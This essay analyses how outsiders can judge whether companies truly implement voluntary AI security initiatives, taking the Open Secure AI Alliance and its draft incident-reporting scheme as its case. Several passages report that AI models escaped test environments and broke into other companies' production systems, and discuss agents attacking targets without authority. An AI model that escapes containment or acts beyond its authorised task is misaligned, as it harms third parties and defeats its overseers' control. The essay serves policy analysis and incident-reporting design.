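# Telling a substantive AI safety commitment from a marketing alliance: what published specifications, code, shared infrastructure and product integration show

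## Endorsing a safety initiative and carrying it out: what an outsider can check

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence often announce voluntary joint efforts to make it safer or more secure. Some sign a list of promises, while others form an alliance under a shared name or write technical standards together. Some members assign engineers to the work for years and others supply only a logo and a sentence for the press release, but on launch day a customer or regulator has little evidence to tell them apart. For instance, the chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026. Its founding post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, listed partners from Adobe to Zscaler and described software projects that several of them run, but attached no duties to joining.

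An initiative is any voluntary joint effort on AI safety or security. Endorsing an initiative means only supporting it in public, by signing, joining or supplying a quotation. Implementing it means changing products, code or internal practice in the way it calls for. Additionality is the part of a member's action that would not have happened without the initiative, and it is harder to establish than endorsement or implementation.

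A company can endorse an initiative and claim to be carrying it out in the same statement. HPE (2026), the server maker, announced that it was joining NVIDIA's alliance as a founding member, which is endorsement. It added that it was applying open models, agent software and identity frameworks to strengthen its software security, which would count as implementation if somebody checked it. But HPE also wrote that open innovation had long been at the core of how it builds technology. If that is right, it may have been doing the same work anyway.

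### What joining obliges a member to do

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed the pledge in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor these promises, that voluntary measures carry no penalties, and that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some of the wording is also too vague to monitor. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but the text gives no test for whether a team has power.

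An alliance is a group with a name, a mission and a membership list. Its members are obliged to do only what its charter requires. They may have to pay a fee and attend meetings, or just let the alliance print their company's name. If no charter is public, an outsider has no grounds for assuming that members have any duties.

A standards project writes a specification, a document precise enough that two teams could build compatible products from it and a third could test them. A neutral foundation or standards body usually hosts the project and holds its assets and rules so that no single company controls them. Members typically accept the host's rules on procedure and patents, but those duties concern the drafting. A company can therefore help write a standard without ever using it, and non-members can download the finished text and build it into their products.

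An initiative can be both an alliance and a standards project. The Coalition for Secure AI has the name and founding members of an alliance, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it launched in July 2024 under OASIS, a nonprofit that hosts standards and open-source projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). An alliance can also start a standards project after it launches. Within weeks of the launch of NVIDIA's alliance, one of its working groups was drafting guidelines for sharing lessons from security incidents, and the Linux Foundation published the draft as a request for comments, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. A request for comments is a draft open to public criticism before anyone adopts it, so it goes further than an announcement but is not yet a specification.

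### Eight kinds of evidence

The kinds of evidence below run roughly in order of how much work must have taken place for the evidence to exist.

| Evidence | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Anyone | Look for named tasks with dates, and for sentences that a member could later turn out to have broken |
| Charter and budget | Anyone, where the host publishes them | Look for dues, staff, voting rights and grounds for expulsion; a US nonprofit's tax filings show total spending, though rarely one project's share |
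| Specification | Engineers in the field | Try to build from it; count what it requires against what it only recommends |
| Code | Anyone who can read code | Open the repository, the public store that records who changed what and when; work out which employers the contributors have, and whether anyone still answers bug reports |
| Conformance test | A laboratory, a customer or a rival with access to the test and the product | Run the test, which checks that a product does what the specification requires |
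| Shared infrastructure | Mostly the members themselves | Look for a named operator, public counts of entries and members willing to describe their use of it |
| Product integration | Customers and independent researchers | Obtain the version on sale; see whether the feature works, whether it is on by default and what share of the company's products has it |
| Measured result | Researchers with data on outcomes | Compare before with after, or users with non-users, and ask what else changed |

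Initiatives can skip some of these stages or reach them in a different order. A company can ship a protective feature that no specification describes, and a repository can accumulate a lot of code years before anyone writes a charter.

Outsiders' access varies unevenly down the list. Code is halfway down and open to everyone. Shared infrastructure, a service or database that several members run or use together, is lower and nearly closed, because its incident reports are confidential. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they scored the sixteen White House signatories. All of them belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up, so all got credit for joining a forum for sharing information. The scorers would not give a further point for sharing information about risks based on membership alone, because they could not tell whether members did so there.

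A lack of disclosure is therefore hard to interpret. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights, and Wang and colleagues accept that a firm can keep a promise without leaving public evidence of it. But they also found that, for each of their measures of weight security, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point. The need for secrecy explains some missing disclosures, but it is a weaker justification when a company's rivals publish what it withholds.

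Each kind of evidence can mislead in a different way. A company can donate old code to a new initiative and get credit for it twice. It can pass a conformance test with one version of a product and sell another, or ship a feature that stays off unless a customer turns it on. An outsider therefore needs to check dates and coverage (the share of members, products or files to which a measure applies).

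### Costly signals

A signal is something an outsider can observe that gives evidence for or against implementation. The standard account of why some signals are more informative than others comes from the economist Michael Spence. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education when the employer cannot see the applicant's productivity before hiring.

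His example has two groups. Members of the first produce 1 unit of value and members of the second produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2, counting money, time and effort. The employer guesses that anyone with at least *y\** of education belongs to the second group, and pays such people 2 and everyone else 1. Someone in the first group earns 1 without education and nets 2 − *y\** with it, so she skips it if *y\** is greater than 1. Someone in the second group nets 2 − *y\**/2 with education, which is more than 1 if *y\** is less than 2. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the second group gets the education, and the employer's guess is correct. With a threshold below 1, everyone gets that much education and the employer learns nothing from it.

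So a signal must be harder to send for those who lack the quality in question than for those who have it, not just hard for everyone. A press quote fails this test because it takes an hour of a communications officer's time whether or not the company means to do anything. A substantial code contribution does better. A company whose engineers already work on the problem can offer what they have, while an uncommitted one must pull people off other work to produce something that a project's maintainers will accept. *Signaling Games* (2007) distinguishes a pooling equilibrium, in which every type of sender sends the same signal, from a separating one, in which different types choose from sets of signals that do not overlap. The quote comes close to a pooling equilibrium, and the code moves some way towards a separating one.

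Spence also notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. By the same reasoning, a company that contributes excellent code has shown little about its willingness to report its own security incidents. In Spence's example, education makes nobody more productive. With two groups of equal size, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5, and once *y\** exceeds 1, even the productive applicants end up with less than that. A signal can therefore sort people perfectly and produce nothing else of value. An expensive safety summit might do the same, whereas a patch that closes a security hole is useful even if outsiders learn nothing from it about the company that wrote it.

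Costs also fall at different times. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four mechanisms for costly signals in AI. *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that it would hurt to break. *Sunk costs* are incurred at the start, as with a large test facility. *Instalment costs* continue into the future, as with sustained verification. *Reducible costs* are incurred at the start, but the signaller can recover them through later conduct; one of CSET's examples is an investment in more interpretable models. A pledge is a way of tying hands. It takes almost nothing to make, and breaking it hurts the signaller only if an audience notices and cares.

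In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine that weakness in the case of states, asking how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI against the survival of its rivals. They see two difficulties. First, if breaking the promise would gain a state more than it would lose in reputation, an aggressive state can imitate a restrained one, wait, and then renege. Second, intentions change as officials change, so a signal that was honest when sent may be a poor guide a few years later. The stakes for a company in a security alliance are far smaller, but both points apply by analogy. A repository that a company still maintains in 2026 is better evidence of its present intentions than a signature from its 2023 management, which is a fair reason to prefer signals that require continued work or spending.

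### When plain talk carries information

A statement can be informative even when making it does not directly affect anyone's payoff, which economists call cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use an invented job candidate, Sally, to explain when a listener can believe such a statement. In one version, Sally enjoys a demanding job only if she has high ability, so she has no reason to lie about her ability and the employer can believe her. In another, the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

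Most real cases lie between the two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the receiver does not and whose interests only partly overlap with the receiver's. Suppose Sally would like the employer to think her slightly better than she is. Her exact claims are then not credible, because if the employer discounts them by some amount, she adds that amount back. Broad claims can still be credible, because with only a few categories available, the next one up may exaggerate more than she wants and land her in a job she cannot do. In Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium, the sender reports only the broad band in which the truth lies. Under their further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as the two sides' interests converge.

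How much a company's statement about a joint initiative reveals depends on its audience. If a company tells another member "we will run the incident database with you", that partner will plan around the promise and find out within weeks whether it was true. But when a company tells the public it takes security seriously, it wants to be believed whether or not the claim is true. Farrell and Rabin suggest that people take words at their usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. For most launch-day quotations, that reason is the same for every member listed.

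### An illustrative calculation

The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an alliance has 200 members, and only 100 of them are committed, meaning they intend to implement what the alliance calls for and have assigned people to it. An outsider who picks a member at random has an even chance of picking a committed one.

Suppose that 95% of the committed members and 90% of the uncommitted ones gave a quote for the press release. That makes 185 quotes, 95 of them from committed members, so seeing a member's quote should raise the outsider's estimate that the member is committed only from 50% to about 51%. Suppose also that 60% of the committed members and 20% of the uncommitted ones have merged code, meaning that a project's maintainers accepted their code into the repository. That makes 80 members, 60 of them committed, so seeing a member's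 merged code should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

The odds of commitment after a signal equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio between the two rates, which is 95 to 90 in the first case and 60 to 20 in the second. Anything that makes code easier to fake lowers that ratio. If half of the uncommitted members got a trivial change merged, the estimate would rise only to about 55%. The estimate also depends on the starting point. In an alliance where one member in five is committed, merged code at the original rates raises the estimate from 20% to 43%, so the member is still more likely to be uncommitted.

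Of the 15 members that gave no quote, 5 are committed, and of the 120 without merged code, 40 are. Either a missing quote or missing code therefore lowers the estimate to one in three, but missing code is useful for eight times as many members.

Counting signals can overstate the evidence when they come from the same source. Ten quotes from one company are hardly more informative than one, since the same office probably wrote them all. Two code contributions from a single enthusiastic engineer have the same problem.

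### Decoupling: when the policy is sincere and the work does not change

The calculation treats commitment as a single property of a company, but a large organisation may not be committed or uncommitted as a whole. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt offices, policies and programmes because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy and resources whether or not the programmes work. Because these formal structures often conflict with efficient work, organisations keep the structures but let daily activity diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

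When this happens, Meyer and Rowan write, goals become vague, data on performance disappear, and inspection turns into a ritual. They give the example of hospitals, which "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. A company can join an alliance, appoint a head of AI security and write a policy, all in good faith, while its product teams release software as they did before.

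Costly signals are limited evidence of commitment, because an organisation can spend real money on a new department and still decouple it from its actual work. Code, a product on sale or a test run by an outsider is better evidence on this point than an organisation chart. Meyer and Rowan expect success to depend on efficiency where outsiders can easily evaluate the output, and more on ceremony where they cannot, so the second case calls for the most suspicion. Security mostly falls into that case, since a customer can rarely see an attack that failed. An initiative that publishes figures on its own performance, including bad ones, gives up the protection that decoupling offers.

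However, they hold that public displays of confidence also bind the people who make them, who then work behind the scenes to keep things running and avoid embarrassment. Their paper therefore does not support a purely cynical reading.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Three separate questions are easily confused: whether an initiative is real, whether a given member is committed to it, and whether the measure it promotes improves security. A standards project with fifty members can publish excellent specifications because five of them do the work. The project is then real, but the other forty-five members have not shown that they are committed to it. A company may also work hard on a measure even though the alliance that promotes it never meets again.

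The third question is independent of the other two. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell distinguish the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy fails to serve its purpose. They consider the second gap more common and consequential, and argue that it can divert resources from an organisation's core goals. A company with this second gap would do very well on every test of commitment, because it would have devoted real resources to the policy and changed its products.

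Each question therefore needs different evidence. A charter, a budget and a specification help answer the first. Code that an outsider can trace to an employer, and features in products on sale, help answer the second. Only measured results settle the third. A conformance test can mislead here because it shows only that a product meets the specification, not whether meeting the specification stops any attacks.

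"Marketing" and "substantive" work better as hypotheses about particular members and measures than as labels for a whole initiative, because a company may join for the publicity and also fix bugs.

### What endorsement is worth by itself

Signing a safety pledge can do some good before anyone implements it, most obviously by giving critics a written standard that the companies have already accepted. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories, they took all 30 of their indicators verbatim from the commitments. Without the pledge, they would first have had to argue about what an AI company ought to do, and each company could have disputed the standard.

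Endorsement can also help set a norm. Meyer and Rowan observe that once a practice counts as normal, using it displays responsibility and protects an organisation against claims of negligence. If most large AI companies have publicly accepted that they should guard model weights, a company that doesn't guard its own is more open to such claims when something goes wrong, whether or not it signed.

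Some scholars of corporate social responsibility go further. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that a gap between words and deeds is not necessarily bad, because announcing an ambition can prompt an organisation to improve even if it never fully lives up to it. Their later paper, *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), is more guarded. It criticises colleagues for neglecting how talk leads to action, and holds that a public promise is an act in its own right but that its further effects depend on how other people, including employees, take it up. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning cosmetics company, found that high public ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, and that falling short could lead them to see hypocrisy. That harms the company, and it is also one of the few ways a promise without penalties can bind it.

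The case against pledges is that they may take the place of action. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant effort at a company that changes nothing, and a regulator who believes it may put off making rules. These arguments cannot settle the statistical question of how often companies that joined voluntary programmes in older industries went on to behave better, but the wording of a pledge still seems to matter. If a company promises to publish a particular document by a particular date, a critic can ask to see it. The White House text's promise of "protecting children" is harder to check because people can disagree about what counts as protection.

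## The Open Secure AI Alliance: what could be checked at launch and in the months after

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* gives this incident as the reason for the alliance. It reports that closed AI tools blocked the analysis of the attack, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines.

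An outsider could check some things about the alliance on launch day, more on 4 August, when a working group published its first draft, and still more in September, when NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

### 27 July: 37 names and no charter

Press reports gave different figures even for the number of founders. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* mentioned SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and "more than 25 other companies". StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* put the figure at more than 35, and Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* put it at more than 40.

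A list of names is better evidence than any of these totals. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published on launch day, names 37 partners, including NVIDIA and the Foundation itself. The same 37 appear in *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), a blog post in which the software company noze compared the competing counts. According to noze, NVIDIA mentioned more than forty organisations in its own post but named only these 37. Names are also easy to confirm one at a time. HPE and the search-software company Elastic, for example, each published a statement that they had joined.

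Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three large AI developers, were missing from the alliance. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, wrote the day after the launch that their reasons were unclear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did give a reason, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. He worried that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and he wanted mandatory safety testing for all AI models.

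All three absent companies had joined Akrites, an effort to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software that the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced a month earlier, so their absence should not be read as indifference to security. Google and OpenAI had also just signed an industry letter in favour of open weights, Axios reported, so hostility to open models does not explain all of the absences. Meta signed the letter too and is also missing from the list of 37.

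Besides the names, there was little to examine on launch day. noze looked for a detailed governance structure, named leaders, a joint roadmap, a calendar and a first product from more than one member, and found none. It called the launch a statement of intent. noze sells products based on the same idea of open, inspectable AI and admits it is not neutral. Since its bias favours the alliance, its list of gaps deserves some trust.

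An outsider could inspect some code, but it belonged to individual members. NVIDIA had published a new agent framework under its own name on the code-hosting site GitHub. The alliance's announcements did not point to a shared repository until the following week.

### 4 August: a draft, and a longer list of founders

Eight days after the launch, NVIDIA reported in a post that the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon, which had joined that day. NVIDIA also invited members to a group photo at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas and announced the alliance's first joint document, a draft scheme for reporting incidents involving AI agents.

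NVIDIA's launch post changed as the alliance's membership grew. A copy stored on 25 October lists 122 "inaugural partners", including Amazon, but 85 of those names were missing from the launch-day list. Somebody who first read the post in October would conclude that 122 organisations had founded the alliance. The October copy also lacks the figure of more than forty that noze had seen in July.

After the edit, readers can't tell from the page which companies committed before they knew how the launch would go. The change may be routine, since companies often update their web pages and "inaugural" may have come to mean anyone who joined in the first few months. A similar edit could have removed the name of a founder that left, but all 37 launch-day names were still there in October. Outsiders can guard against such edits by saving a copy of a membership page on launch day or by using a web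 archive that keeps dated copies.

The 122 names also include both Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and both IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, so the list represents fewer than 122 independent companies. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were still missing.

### How the Shared AI Findings Exchange would work

The draft describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the draft with other members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Anyone with a GitHub account could comment or propose changes.

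SAFE would be open to model developers, companies that deploy AI, their enterprise customers, security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, cloud and tool providers, and government and standards organisations, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers".

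A member would have to report an incident if its AI system accessed or exploited another organisation's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator began to suspect that it had no authority to do so. Members would also report certain near misses. According to the draft quoted by Axios, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an operator would still have to report an agent that attacked a real company while believing it was in a simulation.

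The member would then preserve the evidence, including the prompts the agent received, its tool calls, logs and credentials, the versions of the model and its safeguards, any human approvals, and a complete timeline. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano told Axios that the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does.

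Axios and Cybersecurity Dive together report five deadlines. The last column shows when each would fall in a hypothetical case where a company discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 June that its agent has entered somebody else's server, assuming every deadline is counted from discovery.

| Deadline | What the member does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected | Monday 1 June |
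| 72 hours | Tells customers of any credible exposure of their data | Thursday 4 June, 9 a.m. |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report | Friday 5 June |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints" | Wednesday 1 July |
| 90 days | Provides an update on the repairs | Sunday 30 August |

SAFE's reviewers would look for failures that recur across incidents. They would examine the whole system around the model, including whether a cloud provider or a testing contractor had undermined a control that everyone assumed was working. The results could be reusable tests, detection rules, model configurations for others to copy, or written guidance. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft's possible recommendations include blocking all outgoing network traffic by default, allowing only listed targets,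 and stopping an agent automatically when the limits of its task are uncertain.

This part of the draft is specific enough for engineers to argue about. An outsider could also check whether a member met the 30-day deadline, at least for incidents that became public another way. But the 30-day report is the only step in the timetable that calls for publication, and its exceptions are broad. Most serious incidents involve lawyers and an investigation, so a member could follow the rules and publish nothing for a long time.

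### Who would run SAFE, and what happens to a member that stays silent

The draft recommends neutral operation, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings, and independent governance that represents the different groups of members. It would apply the same process to open and proprietary AI systems. To put these principles into practice, a governing body would need people, voting rules, a budget and a secure place to keep other companies' secrets.

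The draft is weaker still on non-compliance. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as focused on shared learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement". Neither its announcement nor the coverage by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive mentions any penalty for a member that misses a deadline. Axios wrote that SAFE "would require" companies to disclose certain mishaps, but the requirement would apply only to companies that chose to join, and they would apparently risk only their reputation by breaking it. The alliance's 120 members had signed up to something looser, most of them before the draft existed or on the day it appeared.

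A sensible reason to leave penalties out is that a company that expects punishment has a motive to hide an incident. That is why the drafters took NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points to three features that make the system work. NASA holds the reports, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, enforces the rules. People who file a qualifying report receive a waiver of certain penalties. NASA also removes identifying details before a report enters the database.

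Like this system, SAFE offers confidentiality, but TinyFish found no independent holder of the data and no immunity in the draft. Axios also noted that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect a company that volunteers damaging facts about itself. A private alliance cannot create that protection, because only a legislature or regulator can waive penalties. Under SAFE, companies would therefore accept much of the risk of disclosure without the main benefit that persuades pilots to report.

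Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. He may be right, since security teams already exchange intelligence about attackers, but reporting that your own agent attacked a third party is harder than sharing news of somebody else's attack. Soriano was also speaking before anyone had to file a report. Without legal protection, a company that cared only about publicity would have a strong reason to keep quiet, so the first voluntary report would be a fairly strong signal of commitment.

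The other problem is that SAFE might not cover the developers whose models cause incidents. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the proposal followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, and that neither developer belonged to the alliance. Hugging Face, one of the victims, helped write the draft. If the two developers also stayed out of SAFE, a victim could still report such an incident to the exchange, but the exchange might never receive the agent's own logs.

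### Which members brought something, and how old it was

NVIDIA's posts of 27 July and 4 August together name contributions from 23 members, about 19% of the 122 on the October list. More members may have contributed, because NVIDIA described its August selection as "some of the latest contributions".

The 23 members with a named contribution include 14 of the 37 launch-day members (38%) and nine of the 85 that joined later (11%). The comparison is unfair to the later joiners, which had at most eight days before the August post, and many may not have joined until after it. Still, it gives a reason to be cautious about the headline figure of 120, because the membership more than tripled in a week and most of the new members had no described work.

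Outsiders can download only some of the 23 contributions. By NVIDIA's descriptions, about sixteen members had released source code or model weights. The others are harder to classify. Okta was still developing its examples of how to manage agents' identities, Akamai contributed insights from its existing research reports, and CrowdStrike was adapting an NVIDIA model for its own product. NVIDIA described Wiz's tool for finding security flaws but did not say it was available to others.

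The table below shows how old seven of the listed projects are. An outsider can look up each project's release history and licence in its repository.

| Project and what it does | Member credited | First public release | Licence | Main maintainer or host | Older than the alliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE/SPIRE: gives software services identities that others can verify | HPE | 2017 | Apache 2.0 | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | Yes, by about nine years |
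| Kanister: backs up and restores application data | Veeam | 2017 | Apache 2.0 | Veeam's Kasten unit | Yes, by over eight years |
| Cedar: a language for rules about who may do what | Amazon | 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Amazon | Yes, by about three years |
| garak: scans language models for weaknesses | NVIDIA | 2023 | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA | Yes, by about three years |
| PyRIT: automates attacks on AI systems for testing | Microsoft | 2024 | MIT | Microsoft | Yes, by over two years |
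| NOOA: a research framework for building agents | NVIDIA | July 2026 | Open source | NVIDIA | No, it came out with the launch |
| Shieldstral: a model that classifies unsafe content | Mistral | 4 August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Mistral | No, it came out eight days later |

The first five projects would exist even if NVIDIA had never founded the alliance. Kasten released Kanister before Veeam bought the company, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts SPIFFE/SPIRE, is part of the Linux Foundation. noze took the same view of the whole launch, saying that most of the named contributions already existed and were being brought together under the alliance.

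Several groups can also claim the same project. Cisco's entries include Project CodeGuard, which the Coalition for Secure AI counts among its own projects. Hugging Face had offered Safetensors, its safe file format for model weights, to the PyTorch Foundation.

NVIDIA was open about the age of this work. It wrote that HPE "contributes to" SPIFFE/SPIRE, which is accurate, and that other members "have also been building" their tools. But the word "contribution" is misleading in an announcement about a new alliance, because readers naturally take it to mean that the member gave the alliance something it did not have before. For most entries in the table, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that the member already maintained a useful tool and agreed to have it listed. That is still worth knowing, but it is almost no help in judging whether the alliance led to work that would not have happened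 without it.

The two new releases are better candidates, but their timing could mean that the alliance prompted the work, that it brought forward a release the company had already planned, or that the company picked a day when journalists would be paying attention. An outsider could learn more from changes made to the older projects after July, especially those that let one member's tool work with another's.

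A few of the listed items combine the work of several members. Okta's examples connect business applications to agents running in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for restricting what an agent can reach. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. This is joint engineering, but all three build on an NVIDIA product, so they also help spread NVIDIA's software. A connection between two members' tools with no NVIDIA component would be better evidence that the alliance exists independently of its founder.

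Almost none of the entries come with a measured result. Uber's is the most concrete. Its system for detecting misbehaving agents handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day across 30,000 devices, and the company has released key components of it. That figure shows that the software works at scale inside Uber, but not whether anyone else has adopted the released parts. CrowdStrike reported 96% accuracy in an internal test of how well a model writes search queries for investigators. Neither company gave a figure for attacks prevented.

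### What NOOA does not do

NOOA, short for NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agent, was the main new code at the launch. It is a research framework for connecting a model to its harness so that the agent's behaviour is easier to test, trace and audit. The Linux Foundation cited it as an example of a company contributing working code and "not just thoughts about the need for safety".

NVIDIA warns that NOOA is "not a containment boundary". It gives developers a clearer record of what an agent built with it did, but they must use something else to keep the agent out of systems it should not touch. The July incident began when models escaped from an isolated test environment. A framework like NOOA could have helped people reconstruct what happened, but it would not by itself have kept the models in. Of the products NVIDIA lists, OpenShell is the one meant to restrict an agent.

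The warning counts in NVIDIA's favour, because a company interested only in publicity has little reason to tell users what its showpiece cannot do. The warning also shows why an outsider should read a project's documentation as well as its press release. A customer who read only that NOOA made "advanced AI safety capabilities more accessible" could easily have mistaken it for a protective barrier.

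### September: the move to a neutral host

On 2 September, the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over governance of the alliance. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the change. He had found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed an industry consortium. He expected the move to make it easier for others to contribute code and research without appearing to join an NVIDIA programme. He also asked why NVIDIA had not done this at the start.

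Many readers could have thought the alliance already had a neutral host. Linuxiac's headline in July credited NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation with forming the alliance together, and noze wrote that the Foundation supplied the governance structure. The Foundation had joined as one of the 37 partners, though it described its role as a neutral home. The alliance benefited from some of the reputation of having a neutral host for five weeks before it formally had one.

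The Linux Foundation (2026) issued a formal press release about the same transfer on 14 September, twelve days after the first announcement. Someone who counts news items as signs of progress would count three, one in July when the Foundation joined the alliance and two in September about the alliance joining the Foundation, for what amounts to one relationship and one transfer.

The transfer reduced NVIDIA's control somewhat. The alliance's website now carries the Linux Foundation's copyright notice, and new members enrol through the Foundation. If NVIDIA lost interest, another group of members could more easily carry on. But a neutral host does not create work or oblige anyone to do it. On 2 September, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the front page of the alliance's site, invited members to contribute tools, collaborate on standards and help shape guidance for policymakers, but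 set no minimum for any of these.

### Lobbying and engineering in the same launch

Critics have good evidence that the alliance is partly a lobbying effort. In a section of the launch post addressed to policymakers, NVIDIA asks them to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns against blanket restrictions. At the time, the US government was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. NVIDIA and dozens of other companies had published their letter in favour of open weights three days earlier. As Axios pointed out, NVIDIA sells chips and gains from every model that creates demand for them.

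The Linux Foundation moved further from security in its launch-day post, asking policymakers not to confuse distillation (training one model on another's outputs) with misappropriation. American officials had been accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, so the request addressed an ongoing political dispute, but it has little to do with protecting software from rogue agents.

John Strand, owner of the firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments step in. Another sceptic in the same article, Gene Moody of the software company Action1, objected that anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls. NVIDIA concedes that people can misuse open models and replies that closed ones carry risks too. Most of the tools it lists protect an organisation's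 own agents or search its own code. They may do that well, but they do not prevent attackers from removing the safety controls on an open model they run themselves.

Supporters can reply that a lobbying campaign did not need most of what followed. Within eight days, five companies put their names to a detailed draft whose duties would be uncomfortable for their own businesses. The draft covers open systems as well as closed ones, so it would expose failures in the kind of model the alliance promotes. NVIDIA gave up formal control after five weeks. Security teams can already download and use garak or PyRIT, regardless of what NVIDIA hopes to gain in Washington.

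Both accounts fit the record up to September, and they are compatible. A chipmaker that opposes government restrictions on open models has a commercial reason to make those models safer, because each serious incident strengthens the case for restricting them. The same interest could weaken the alliance's safety work where safety and openness conflict. SAFE would face that conflict if an investigation found that an attack had succeeded because the attacker could modify an open-weight model. Publishing that finding would hurt the alliance's political case, so it would show that SAFE had some independence from its founder.

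The absence of major developers weakens the alliance in practice more than it discredits its members. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told Muncaster that these developers need to take part and that the industry needs agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its task. As drafted, SAFE provides a way to learn from such a case but does not assign liability for the damage.

### Where progress after September would show

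SAFE was still a proposal when the alliance changed hands. On 2 September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's front page listed it as the only current request for comments and linked to the text. The page named no board or charter and gave no address where companies could send incident reports. The missing charter is weak evidence that none existed, because Linux Foundation projects often keep such documents in a repository, but an exchange that was already operating would presumably have told people how to reach it.

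The announcements don't show whether a consultation opened later in the autumn, or how many people commented on the draft. An outsider can find part of the answer in the repository by checking when the draft changed after 4 August and who proposed the changes. If a cloud provider or a hospital objected and the text then changed, that would show that the consultation was working. A draft that nobody had edited since August would suggest that the five companies had stopped working on it, although they could also be negotiating in private.

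A charter would show who votes, who pays and whether SAFE can expel a member. SAFE should also name the operator of the exchange and disclose whether that operator sells security products to the companies that report to it. It would help to know how many reports the exchange receives, and SAFE could publish that number without identifying anyone.

The most informative document would be a member's public account of an incident caused by its own agent, published within 30 days. Elastic's promise that it "will contribute research, tools, and architectural knowledge" has no date, and neither does SpaceXAI's plan to release the weights of its Grok models, so it is hard to say when either company would have failed to deliver. If a member had accepted the SAFE deadlines and an incident had become public, it would be clear when the member had missed them.

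## The Coalition for Secure AI: reading two years of papers and public repositories

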